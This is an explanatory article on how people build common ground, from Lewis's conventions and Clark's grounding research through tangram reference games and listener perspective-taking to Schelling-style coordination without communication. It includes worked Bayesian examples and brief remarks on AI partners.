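# What shared context humans and AI systems need to coordinate without explicit instruction

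## What is common ground, and what does it let partners leave unsaid?

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that people share and take each other to share. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers study it because it explains how people coordinate with very few words. People now give AI systems requests as brief as the ones they give colleagues, and whether a brief request works depends on what the person and the system already share.

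A speaker who says "Meet me on the patio" leaves much of what the listener needs to know unsaid. The listener has to understand English and recognise the sentence as a request. She has to know which patio the speaker means, if the building has two, and how to get there. She has to know whether to come at once or at the hour they usually eat lunch. She should have some idea what the meeting is for, so she knows whether to bring a laptop or a sandwich and whether a colleague may come along. If it rains, she has to guess whether the speaker wanted fresh air or a talk, since a talk can move to the lobby. She also needs a sense of how long to wait and whether she may finish her phone call first.

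The philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought the term "common ground" into the study of conversation in 1978. On his account, speakers presuppose roughly what they take to be the common ground of everyone in the conversation, and each new remark changes it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe the speaker as trying to add to the common ground while choosing words to fit what is already there. *Common Ground*, by the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), gives the example of two tennis players, who must assume that they share the rules, the ability to serve and volley, a perception of the court and a commitment to the game in progress.

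Common knowledge is stricter than common ground. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common ground also includes beliefs and assumptions, which may turn out to be false.

### Conventions and pacts

Much of what the patio request leaves out is convention. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) started from a puzzle by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people must meet in New York without having been told where and without communicating. Each wants to go where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects to find them. They may both choose a place that stands out (a focal point). But if two friends keep meeting at the lost-and-found booth in Grand Central Station, each grows more confident that the other will be there, and the booth eventually becomes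 their usual meeting place by convention.

Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how members of a population act when they repeatedly face a coordination problem. They conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform if the others do. A different regularity would also have worked if people had settled on it. All of this is common knowledge among them. Driving on the right is the usual example. Words are also conventions. English speakers say "dog" where French speakers say "chien", and either word works as long as the people around you use it too.

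A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something. Two colleagues might call the paved strip behind the loading dock "the patio". Each uses the name because the other expects it, which is close to Lewis's idea of convention, and some papers do call such a pact an ad hoc convention. In practice, a speaker can rely on a convention with any stranger from the right community, whereas a new employee sent to "the patio" would look for an actual patio.

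### Grounding, and how much understanding is enough

Partners have to maintain both their pacts and their plans. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, explain why with the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet. The pianists have to coordinate on content, by playing the same piece, and on process, by keeping time with each other. They need a great deal of common ground to settle on the piece, and they have to update it from moment to moment to keep time.

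People update their common ground in conversation by grounding, which means giving and seeking evidence that the hearer has understood. This evidence can be positive, such as "uh-huh" or a fitting next step, or negative, such as "What?" Clark reports a real exchange in which a man stumbles over a question about whether a woman and her husband have a car. She repeats "Have a car?", he says "Yeah", and then she answers no. She could not treat his question as mutually understood until he said "Yeah", and he could not be sure it was until she answered.

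People stop working to establish common ground once speaker and hearer both believe that the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes. Researchers call this threshold the grounding criterion. An "OK" is enough to confirm lunch on the patio, but a pilot reads a clearance back to the controller because a misheard digit could kill people.

According to the related principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to keep their combined effort low. It often takes less effort for a speaker to offer a rough description and let the hearer question or improve it than to compose the ideal one alone. People who repeatedly describe the same abstract tangram figures to each other end up with very short names for them. This collaboration depends on the hearer being able to respond. Newspaper reporters get no "uh-huh" from their readers, so, as Clark notes, they have to imagine what kind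 of people they are writing for and infer what those people will already know.

### What entitles a speaker to assume that something is shared

Before getting any evidence back, a speaker has to choose words, and so has to judge what the hearer shares. Clark and Marshall set out three main grounds for that judgment in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981).

One basis for common ground is membership of the same community. If Ann and Bob both know that they are psychiatrists, Ann can mention Freud's theory of neurosis without explaining it. She assumes that they both recognise their common membership and that everyone in the community knows the theory. Either assumption can be unreliable. An educated American can count on another to know who the first president was, but less so to know that Colorado lies southwest of South Dakota. People make an effort to show which communities they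 belong to, and strangers try to find out, as when a tourist asks "Are you from around here?" before asking for directions.

Another is physical copresence, or seeing the same things together. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann needs to assume only that Bob is looking when she is, paying attention, and rational. Clark and Marshall treat this as the strongest evidence people ordinarily get.

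Linguistic copresence, or having talked about a thing, is somewhat weaker evidence. After Ann says "I bought a candle yesterday", she can refer to "the candle" only if Bob understood her and still remembers. Their general rule is that weaker evidence requires stronger assumptions.

Partners also combine these grounds. Ann can say that she bought a candle "but the wick had broken off", though nobody has mentioned a wick. Her listener knows about the candle from the conversation, and knows from their shared culture that candles have wicks. Common ground also doesn't have to be complete before the speaker begins. "Please pass the salt" works on someone who had not noticed any salt, because the request prompts him to look for it. The partners only need a shared starting point beforehand, from which the hearer can work out the rest.

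A short request relies on several kinds of knowledge, which rest on these grounds in different ways. In the table, "conventions of play" are the regular ways partners divide up the moves in a game or joint task and interpret each other's moves.

| Kind of shared knowledge | In the patio request | Usual ground for assuming it |
|---|---|---|
| Language and culture | What "meet" and "patio" mean | Same community |
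| Names for things | That "the patio" is the strip behind the loading dock | Earlier talk, or same community for public names |
| Conventions of play | That whoever arrives first takes a table while the other gets coffee | Same community, or practice together |
| Norms of priority and timing | Who waits for whom, and how late counts as late | Same community |
| A view of the task | That the tables are wet, or taken | Seeing the same things together |
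| A person's purposes and standards | Why the speaker wants to meet, and what would satisfy them | Earlier talk |

The last row looks the most fragile. A hearer can't see a speaker's purpose and can infer it only roughly from the speaker's community, so the hearer depends heavily on what that speaker has said before.

Clark distinguishes communal common ground, which people share with a vast number of strangers, from personal common ground, which comes from events that particular people went through together. He thinks chatbots are short of both. They have no biography to share, and people do not identify them as engineers, Lutherans or ski buffs, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can bring up leptons as she would with another physicist. This holds up better as a claim about what she can reasonably assume than as a claim about what chatbots can discuss. Current models can now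 discuss a good deal of particle physics, but she may still lack the ordinary signs that would entitle her to count on that.

### Why it is not enough that both partners know

Two partners can both know the relevant fact and still lack what they need. Clark and Marshall wrote a series of stories to show this. In each one, Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", and she means *Monkey Business*.

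Suppose Ann and Bob both read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*. Then only Ann sees the late edition, which corrects this to *Monkey Business*. If she now asks her question, Bob will think of the wrong film, so he has to know about the correction too.

Now suppose Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later finds the page with his circle on it, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. Both of them know that the film is *Monkey Business*, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob still misunderstands her question. He believes that she is going by the early edition, so he thinks she is asking about *A Day at the Races*.

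Adding another layer of knowledge does not solve the problem. Suppose Ann marks the correction in blue and watches, unobserved, as Bob finds her mark. Bob knows that she knows about the correction. But he thinks that she thinks he is still going by the early edition, so he may conclude that she expects him to pick the wrong film. Clark and Marshall give a method for extending the example, so that for any finite number of layers there is a story in which the reference fails at the next one. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) makes the same point about coordination in groups, that however deep the knowledge goes, a still deeper layer may change who knows what.

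A private inference does not create common ground, even if it is correct. In an example from *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, a man knows that a woman comes from New Zealand and concludes that she can name its prime minister. He may well be right, but she has no way of knowing that he has drawn this conclusion. If she tells him where she is from, that fact becomes common ground, and his conclusion can too. This is why people say aloud things that everyone present already knows.

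### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, used money to test whether ordinary people care about the difference. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. The study included four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

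In the game one player was a butcher and the other a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit, or hot dog buns, which paid more if the butcher made hot dogs. Joint work paid off only on days when conditions were good, and the experimenters varied how the news of a good day arrived:

- With private knowledge, a player learned that conditions were good and had no information about what the partner knew.
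- With shared knowledge, a messenger's reports added one or two layers. The player knew that the partner knew, or knew in addition that the partner knew that the player knew.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

Kyle Thomas, the lead author, summed up the results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015): about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the Association for Psychological Science's report of a 2016 lecture by Steven Pinker, a co-author, gives the same pattern with slightly different figures of about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

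Players in the shared conditions knew that their partner had the news, and roughly half of them took the risk, although by the strict argument that knowledge falls short. The rest played safe. People seem to treat a layer or two of shared knowledge as decent odds. *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition* (Deutchman, 2023) offers an explanation based on confidence. Adult participants played a game in which a group had to raise a minimum sum, and common knowledge of that minimum increased contributions by making people more certain that others would contribute. By the age of six, children could use common knowledge to coordinate.

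If confidence is what matters, people may not need perfect common knowledge. *Beyond unison*, an article on joint music-making, points to formal work on a weaker state in which everyone believes something with high probability, believes with high probability that everyone else does, and so on. When that probability is close to one, people can coordinate about as well as they can with common knowledge. *Uncommon Knowledge*, an Oxford dissertation, argues against the importance of common knowledge in explaining social behaviour. The butcher and baker results do not refute that view, because they show that people coordinate better after hearing a loudspeaker than after hearing a messenger, but not what the listeners are thinking.

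### How people manage without the endless chain

People probably don't establish common ground by checking every layer. Clark calculates that the first four layers contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 propositions for two people, and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. Clark and Marshall doubt that people ordinarily check even a shortened list, and say that people easily lose track of anything more complex than the fourth condition. In one study they cite, no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could handle the simplest case of thinking about what someone thinks about one's own thoughts, yet children of six to eight use phrases like "the dog" properly much of the time. Clark and Marshall admit that this argument is not conclusive.

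Their alternative comes from Lewis and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. People look for a basis, a state of affairs that supports all the layers at once. A basis must meet three conditions: both partners have reason to believe that it holds, it indicates to each of them that the other has reason to believe this too, and it indicates the fact in question. The candle on the table qualifies. Ann sees it, sees Bob seeing it, and can assume that he reasons as she does. Because she could derive any layer from this, she doesn't need to, and can simply remember that she and Bob know about the candle together.

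De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people reason from public events in this way. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, both are in the garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, Sally learns by phone about the crash and that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know she has found out. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward had particular thoughts. For the public events, their certainty averaged 87.7 out of 100 that he was thinking of the event itself, and still averaged 72.5 for a thought with six layers of "she knows that I know".

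The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. After a public event, 63.3% said yes, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew what the other knew. In a second study, with animated films and 57 participants, the figures were 89.5% after a public event and 17.5% when each character had seen the event privately. The samples are small, and because participants judged fictional characters, the studies do not show anyone coordinating. They do offer evidence that people consider what others know. The butcher and baker game could not show this, because a public announcement might have prompted people to cooperate directly, much as a full moon cues corals to spawn.

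People also infer more layers of belief than a situation supports. In the second study, participants gave ratings of 30 to 35.5 to layered beliefs that a purely private observer had no grounds to hold. De Freitas and colleagues call this recursion extrapolation, which means going from knowing something to assuming that it is openly known. Two of the three authors made the same mistake, crediting a one-sided situation with one layer too many, and this shaped the study's design before the third author noticed.

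## How do people build shared references and judge what a partner knows?

When two people look at an odd shape, one may see a ballerina and the other a person leaning left with a tail. Neither their language nor any community they belong to has a name for the shape, so they have to agree on one before they can refer to it briefly. Psychologists use reference games to study how people do this. In these games, a director describes an object and a matcher has to pick it out from a set.

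### Twelve figures, six rounds

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, adapted a task that Robert Krauss and his colleagues had devised in the 1960s into the form that researchers still use, now also with AI partners. Two Stanford students sat with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards, which showed tangram figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had cards laid out in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to put her own cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair started again, for six rounds in all. Each of the eight pairs took about 25 minutes, and the error rate was only 2%.

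In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words per figure and took 3.7 turns to get it placed. By the sixth, they needed 8 words and about one turn. One director began by saying that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", with two arms stuck out in front. In the second round he asked for "the person ice skating that has two arms?" From the fourth round on, he called it the ice skater.

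The director's grammar changed too. In the first round every director described the figures ("a person who's..."), and after that they nearly always referred to them as things already known ("the person..."). They could have done this from the start, since they knew both partners had identical cards. In a pilot with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" immediately, but nobody did this with the tangrams because the partners had not yet agreed on how to see them.

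Settling on a reference takes what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call an acceptance cycle. The director presents a description, and the matcher accepts it by saying "okay" or letting the conversation move on. If she can't accept it, one of them repairs, expands or replaces it, and the cycle repeats with the new version. In one exchange, the director said "the rabbit" and the matcher answered with a drawn-out "uh". He added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, and she said okay. In another, the director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed, and in the next round he used her description instead of his own.

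The cycle gets shorter as the pair collects descriptions that have worked. The table gives the percentage of figure placements in which each event happened.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director names the figure, matcher simply accepts | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Matcher asks for more description | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Matcher adds a detail and asks the director to confirm it | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
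| Matcher offers a different description | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One partner checks again after the other has accepted | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Directors start with rough descriptions partly to save effort and, according to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, partly because they often can't know which description a particular matcher will accept. So a director tries one, perhaps with a rising tone to ask whether the matcher accepts it.

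Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, associate the psychologist David Olson and the philosopher Paul Grice with an older view that speakers say just enough to distinguish the object from the alternatives. If so, descriptions in the tangram task should shorten towards the end of each round, because each card the pair places leaves fewer candidates, and they should shorten as much in round six as in round one. Instead, they shortened by 4.6 words per position in round one, 1.0 in round two and 0.4 in round six. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because an eight-word description has less room to shrink, but the drop also became smaller relative to the average length. From the first card to the last, descriptions shortened by about 50 words in round one, when they averaged 41 words, and by 4 to 5 words in round six, when they averaged 8. By then the pair had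 a name for each figure and used it whether there were eleven other cards left or two.

The names were mostly analogies. A director often began by saying what the whole figure looked like, such as a burning candle, and then described its geometry (a diamond for the top, a long column) so that the matcher could be sure of finding it. By round six, 77% of references used an analogy alone. Pairs seldom referred to their own history, as in "the one we got confused on last time", and did so only when they had no better description.

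### Names that outlast their reason

If a name is an agreement, people should keep using it even when a shorter one would do. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested this in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation* (1996). They first gave pairs a set of pictures with only one shoe, so "the shoe" was enough. Then the set changed to include other shoes, and speakers had to switch to something like "the pennyloafer". When the original set came back, many speakers kept saying "the pennyloafer", even though "the shoe" would have worked again.

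A speaker who said only as much as the situation required would have gone back to "shoe". Brennan and Clark concluded that people who name an object are proposing a way of seeing it, and that once a partner accepts the name, they keep using it until they have a reason to change. They also found that speakers used more hedges, such as "sort of", in early rounds and when the alternatives were easy to confuse. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, interpret these hedges as signs that speakers are unsure whether their partner will understand.

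However, the same behaviour could come from habit, if "pennyloafer" is now the word that comes to mind for that picture regardless of the partner. Metzing and Brennan tested this on listeners in *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003). Each participant first agreed on a name for an object with an experimenter's accomplice. Later, either the same accomplice or a new one referred to the object, sometimes by a different name. Participants were slow to find the object when their original partner changed the name for no apparent reason, but not when a new partner used the same new name. Habit alone would have slowed them in both cases.

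### Which words drop out

Eight pairs produce too little text to show how a long description becomes a short one. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed 83 pairs who did the tangram task online, typing to each other in a chat box. On each of 72 trials, the director saw one of twelve figures highlighted. The matcher clicked on a figure, and both players then saw the target and the matcher's choice.

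As the game goes on, people drop some kinds of words more than others. Between the first round and the last, the number of pronouns fell by 94% and the number of determiners such as "the" by 91%, while nouns fell by only 59%. If people were dropping words at random, all kinds should disappear at about the same rate.

People seem to shorten their descriptions by cutting whole phrases. When they cut "and arms in front", for example, the small words "and" and "in" go too. This differs from telegram style, where people drop the small grammatical words first and "the dancer with the leg" becomes "dancer leg". Hawkins, Frank and Goodman tested this by counting the links between dropped words in the grammatical structure of the sentence. The average distance was 2.77 links, slightly below the 2.90 or more expected if people dropped words at random and the 3.03 or more expected if they dropped small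 grammatical words first.

The words that remain tend to be the distinctive ones. A director may say "rabbit" about only one of the twelve figures in the first round, but "diamond" or "head" about several. The most distinctive word in the first description of a figure appeared in the last description 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 2.5% to 6.6% for a word picked at random from the same first description. Pairs also came up with new names in later rounds. Only 57% of the words in final descriptions had appeared in the first round, and one pair didn't start saying "portrait" until the third. Different pairs ended up with different names for the same figure, and each pair then kept its own.

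People don't shorten their descriptions through practice alone. Directors shortened their description of a figure more after the matcher had chosen it correctly than after a mistake. For example, a mistake on the rabbit led to a relatively fuller description of the rabbit next time, but it did not make the director wordier about whatever figure came next. In a 1992 study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, Hupet and Chantraine asked people to describe the same figures repeatedly for a partner who would only see the descriptions later. Those descriptions did not get shorter, and some grew.

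### Learning what a partner means by a word

Hawkins and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why descriptions start long, why they shrink, and why they grow again with a stranger. A speaker in this model doesn't know exactly what a given partner takes each word to mean. She starts with probabilities for the possible meanings (a prior), watches what the partner does, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. She chooses her words by weighing how well they will work against how much effort they take:

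value = (1 − w) × log(probability that the listener picks the right object) − w × length

The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much she cares about brevity. Since she is unsure how the partner understands the words, she averages the first part over the meanings he might give them.

Descriptions start long because the logarithm makes misleading the listener much worse than leaving him unsure. In one simulation, a speaker has two words for an object, and each has a 55% chance of meaning that object to her listener and a 45% chance of meaning the wrong one. If she uses one word, she misleads him 45% of the time. If she uses both, they both mislead him only about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45). They are both right about 30% of the time, and in the other half of cases they contradict each other and leave him no worse off than before. So using both is better at first. After a few successes, one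 word is nearly as good as two, and she drops the other. The simulated speakers went from about 1.5 words to about 1.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the updating. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 0.6 probability that her partner takes "the dancer" to mean figure A. If he does, he will choose figure A with probability 0.9, because people sometimes make mistakes. If he doesn't, he will still choose it by luck with probability 0.2.

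She says "the dancer" and he chooses A. He may have done so because he shares the name (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54) or because he guessed correctly (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). The chance that he shares it is now 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 0.87. A second success would raise it to 0.97. If he had chosen the wrong figure the first time, her belief would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.16.

She can also work out that the short name's chance of working has risen from 0.62 before the first attempt to 0.88 after two successes. At some point during that rise, adding "with one leg out behind" stops being worth the effort.

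In this model, partners learn different things from a mistake. When the listener picks the wrong figure and then sees the right one, he learns what the speaker meant by the word, and she learns what he took it to mean. Each may then move towards the other's usage, so they can misunderstand each other again. In the simulations, pairs who succeeded on the first trial quickly settled on a shared name, while the outcome for pairs who failed depended on what they did later.

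A rival explanation is priming, the tendency to reuse words one has just heard, which could bring two partners' vocabularies together without either reasoning about the other. Hawkins and colleagues accept that priming plays a part, but object that it doesn't explain why partners settle on a short description when they could keep repeating the long one. Speakers also shorten their descriptions when the listener isn't allowed to talk and only a signal shows that he chose correctly, so they can't be reusing the listener's words.

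### What carries over to a stranger

In their 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds with someone who hadn't heard any of the earlier conversation. Speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. Misunderstandings remained rare throughout, at about 2.3%.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that people have expectations about each partner and about the community that partners come from, and that they learn a little about the community from each partner. Speakers with a single mental dictionary for everybody would have kept using the short names with a new partner. If they instead had a separate dictionary for each person, they would always start over, and it is hard to see how a community could develop a common vocabulary.

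In the dancer example, suppose the speaker thinks she is equally likely to be in either of two communities. In the first, 90% of people take "the dancer" to mean figure A, and in the second, 30% do. The probability that her first partner takes it to mean figure A is then 0.6, as before. The chance that he succeeds twice is 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.733 in the first community and 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.271 in the second. If he does, her belief that she is in the first community rises from 0.5 to 0.73. For a new partner from the same community, she should therefore start at 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 0.74.

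| Belief that the partner takes "the dancer" to mean A | One dictionary for everybody | A separate dictionary for each partner | Partner and community together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner, at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First partner, after two successes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Second partner, at the start | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Third partner, at the start, if the second also succeeded twice | over 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

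In the last column, the short name has a 0.72 chance of working on the second partner's first trial. That is lower than the 0.88 she had reached with the first partner, so she goes back to a fuller description, but it doesn't need to be as full as her first because the chance is still above the 0.62 she began with.

By the same calculation, failure with a new partner barely weakens an old agreement. If the second partner gets "the dancer" wrong twice, her belief that he shares the name falls to 0.04, and her starting belief for a third partner is only 0.48. Her belief about the first partner drops slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93. She has learned that the name is less common than she thought, but that gives her little reason to stop using it with the first partner, who understands it.

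Hawkins and colleagues tested the model on 92 people online, in groups of four. Each person played sixteen trials with each of the other three in turn, always using the same four tangrams. Descriptions got shorter as a pair played and longer again when the partner changed. The first description people gave each new partner also got shorter with each change. Of the three ways of keeping a dictionary, only the combined one predicts all of this. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

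One comparison in the study is weaker than the rest. If people used the same vocabulary with every partner, they should carry habits from their first partner into the second pairing and agree less with the new person. In simulations based on this assumption, agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85%. The real players showed no sign of a drop, but there were only 23 groups, and the researchers counted two descriptions as agreeing if they shared a single content word, so they could have missed a small one. The groups were also tiny and closed. By the second pairing, everyone had already talked about the same four figures with someone else in the group, which made it unusually safe for players to expect a new partner to understand them.

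### Finding out what a partner doesn't know

The speaker in the example started at 0.6, but a real speaker would have to estimate that number. For words that a community already uses, she can base her estimate on whether her partner belongs to that community.

But people often don't know at the start which communities a partner belongs to. In *References in conversation between experts and novices* (1987), Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark studied how people find out. They asked pairs to arrange pictures of New York landmarks by talking about them. Some participants knew the city and others did not. Partners worked out each other's level of knowledge almost immediately and adjusted what they said. Speakers could use the names of buildings with partners who knew New York, but had to describe what was in the picture to those who didn't.

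Partners can quickly tell what each other knows from how they respond to a name. Suppose a director says "the Citicorp Building?" and the matcher asks whether that is the one with the slanted top. The director can now tell that the matcher is working from the picture and that the name meant little to her. The matcher has also learned the name, so both can use it from then on. Isaacs and Clark found that experts generally supplied names and novices picked them up, which made the pairs more efficient. Two people can therefore coordinate despite missing background if it comes to light early and one of them can fill it in.

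Without such clues, people have to estimate what others know. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss tested the accuracy of these estimates in *Coordination of knowledge in communication* (1992). Participants judged how many other people could identify various things, including pictures of public figures, and the researchers compared these judgments with how many actually could. The estimates were reasonably accurate but biased towards the participant's own knowledge. People who recognised a face tended to give higher estimates of how many others would recognise it.

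How much this bias matters depends on feedback. A speaker who has always called figure A "the dancer" might put the probability that her partner knows the name at 0.8, when 0.6 would be right. If he then chooses the wrong figure, her estimate falls to 0.33. That is higher than the 0.16 she would have reached from an accurate start, but low enough to make her explain. If she doesn't see his mistake, her estimate stays at 0.8 and she keeps using a name he doesn't know.

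Mistakes often don't show, partly because listeners hide them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who rejects a description may look ignorant and may offend the speaker, who evidently thought it was good enough. So she has a reason to let it pass, or even pretend to understand, and hope the meaning becomes clear later. In the online tangram game, matchers who wrote nothing in the first round chose wrongly 23% of the time, compared with 20% for those who wrote something, a difference that could easily be chance. Matchers may have written more often about the difficult figures, so the comparison doesn't show that asking is useless. It does suggest that a director could tell very little from a matcher's silence, and learned whether she had understood only when she clicked on a figure.

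Typing makes it harder to establish shared references. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study by Philip Cohen (1985) in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump, either by telephone or by keyboard. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask their partner to identify a part before going on. Those at the keyboard couldn't interrupt as precisely or use their tone of voice, and they checked their partner's understanding in less detail.

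### Do listeners start from their own point of view?

A person can know what a partner can't see and still fail to use that knowledge in time. Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested this in *Taking perspective in conversation* (2000). A participant and a director sat on opposite sides of a set of open shelves that held various objects. Some compartments had a back, so only the participant could see into them. In a typical case, there were three candles of different sizes, and the smallest was hidden from the director. When she asked for the small candle, she had to mean the middle-sized one, since she could see only that and the large one.

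The participants could see which compartments had backs, but their eyes often went to the hidden candle, and sometimes they reached for it. Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners first interpret what they hear from their own point of view, then use what they know about the speaker to correct mistakes. Starting from your own view is quick and usually right, because two people in the same room mostly see the same things.

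In 1996, Horton and Keysar similarly found that speakers describing a shape took account of what their partner could see when they had time to plan, but stopped doing so when they had to speak quickly.

Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell disputed the conclusion about listeners in *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (2003). They objected that the hidden object in Keysar's experiment was also the best match for the words. "The small candle" best describes the smallest of the three candles, so listeners would look at that one for that reason alone. In their first experiment, the hidden object was identical to a visible one, so both fitted the description equally well. The hidden object still interfered somewhat, but at every stage listeners were more likely to look at the one both people knew about.

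In Hanna and colleagues' second experiment, the speaker was sometimes wrong about what was in front of the listener. Listeners still found the intended object quickly by interpreting the description according to what the speaker mistakenly believed. The researchers concluded that common ground affects interpretation from the earliest moments, though listeners can't completely ignore what only they can see.

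Both sides therefore agree that objects the speaker can't see interfere, and that listeners usually end up identifying the right object. They disagree about whether there is a first stage in which common ground plays no part. The 2003 results are hard to reconcile with such a stage, which should have delayed the preference for shared objects. They fit better with the idea that listeners weigh common ground together with everything else, including how well each object fits the words. A listener might start with odds of nine to one that the speaker means something they can both see. If a shared object and a hidden one fit the description equally well, the listener will strongly favor the shared one. But if the hidden one fits nine times better, the two are equally likely, and some people will look at the wrong candle first.

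This doesn't fully excuse the listeners. A glance at the hidden candle may mean very little, but some of Keysar's participants reached for it. The director couldn't see that candle, so she couldn't have been asking for it. Participants who knew this should have been close to certain, rather than nine-to-one confident, that she meant another candle, but they still treated the hidden one as a possibility.

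### Why overhearers understand less

In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark asked whether someone who hears everything two partners say to each other understands it as well as the partners do. A director told a matcher how to arrange twelve figures, while an overhearer listened and tried to arrange the same figures. All three were strangers with the same background information, so the director and matcher had no private history to draw on. The overhearers heard every word but still placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers did.

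The short names that a pair ends up with often mean nothing to a listener who missed the early rounds. A stranger who hears "martini" can't know that it is short for an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand. Hawkins and colleagues note that these names are at least as short as the descriptions people write for themselves to read later.

Overhearers who were there from the beginning also did worse than matchers, which missing history can't explain. Schober and Clark attribute this to overhearers having no part in the acceptance cycle. The director who said "the rabbit" explained that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down, only because the matcher hesitated. If she had seen the rabbit at once, she would have said "okay" and he would have gone on to the next figure. An overhearer who was still looking for the rabbit, or an AI system working from the transcript, would have got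 no more help. An overhearer also can't offer his own description. The matcher who saw a guy pointing to the left got the director to call the figure that from then on, but an overhearer who saw a teapot would have had to translate every time.

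## Can people and AI systems coordinate without communicating at all?

Partners who can't communicate must decide separately what to do, and they succeed only if they choose the same answer. People manage this far more often than chance would predict. AI models have often done even better in recent tests, but mostly with other models as partners. These results may not carry over to human partners, because a model may not choose the answer that is obvious to a person.

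### Why game theory can't pick the meeting place

Thomas Schelling put his puzzle about meeting in New York to a group of people for *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. When he asked people to call heads or tails while trying to match a partner, 36 called heads and six called tails.

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Meeting at Grand Central is an equilibrium, since neither person gains by going elsewhere while the other is there. But so is meeting at the Empire State Building, or on any street corner in the city. If all these places are equally good, the theory gives no reason to prefer one.

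The standard theory also ignores what the options are called. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that players who ignore the names can only choose at random. With n options, two players match with probability 1/n, so two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 would match 1% of the time.

For such players, calling the same side of a coin is no easier than calling opposite sides. Real people find matching much easier because they can both say heads. To call opposite sides, they would need some way to know which of them should say tails.

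### Measuring agreement

Researchers measure this kind of success with the coordination index, the chance that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If there are n players, and m of them chose a particular option, then:

index = sum over all options of m × (m − 1), divided by n × (n − 1)

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of players, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 match, so two players picked at random match 40% of the time.

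To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options, which gives 2.0 here. On this scale, random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on one of five options scores 5.

### How people find the same answer

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who just picked an answer with people who were trying to match a partner. Those trying to match agreed more often, so shared tastes alone don't explain their matches.

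Ballestero and colleagues repeated the comparison with 301 people in the United States on November 24, 2025. Participants answered twelve questions, such as naming a flower, a city or a letter of the alphabet. Those who simply picked an answer agreed 14% of the time, compared with 31% for those offered a bonus for matching and 4% for those offered a bonus for *not* matching.

"Rose" was the answer of 49% of pickers and 84% of those trying to match, and "New York" was the answer of 11% and 50%. When asked for a month, 36% of those trying to match said November, their most common answer, compared with 11% of pickers. They were probably using the date. Everyone taking the survey knew it was November and could expect the others to know it too.

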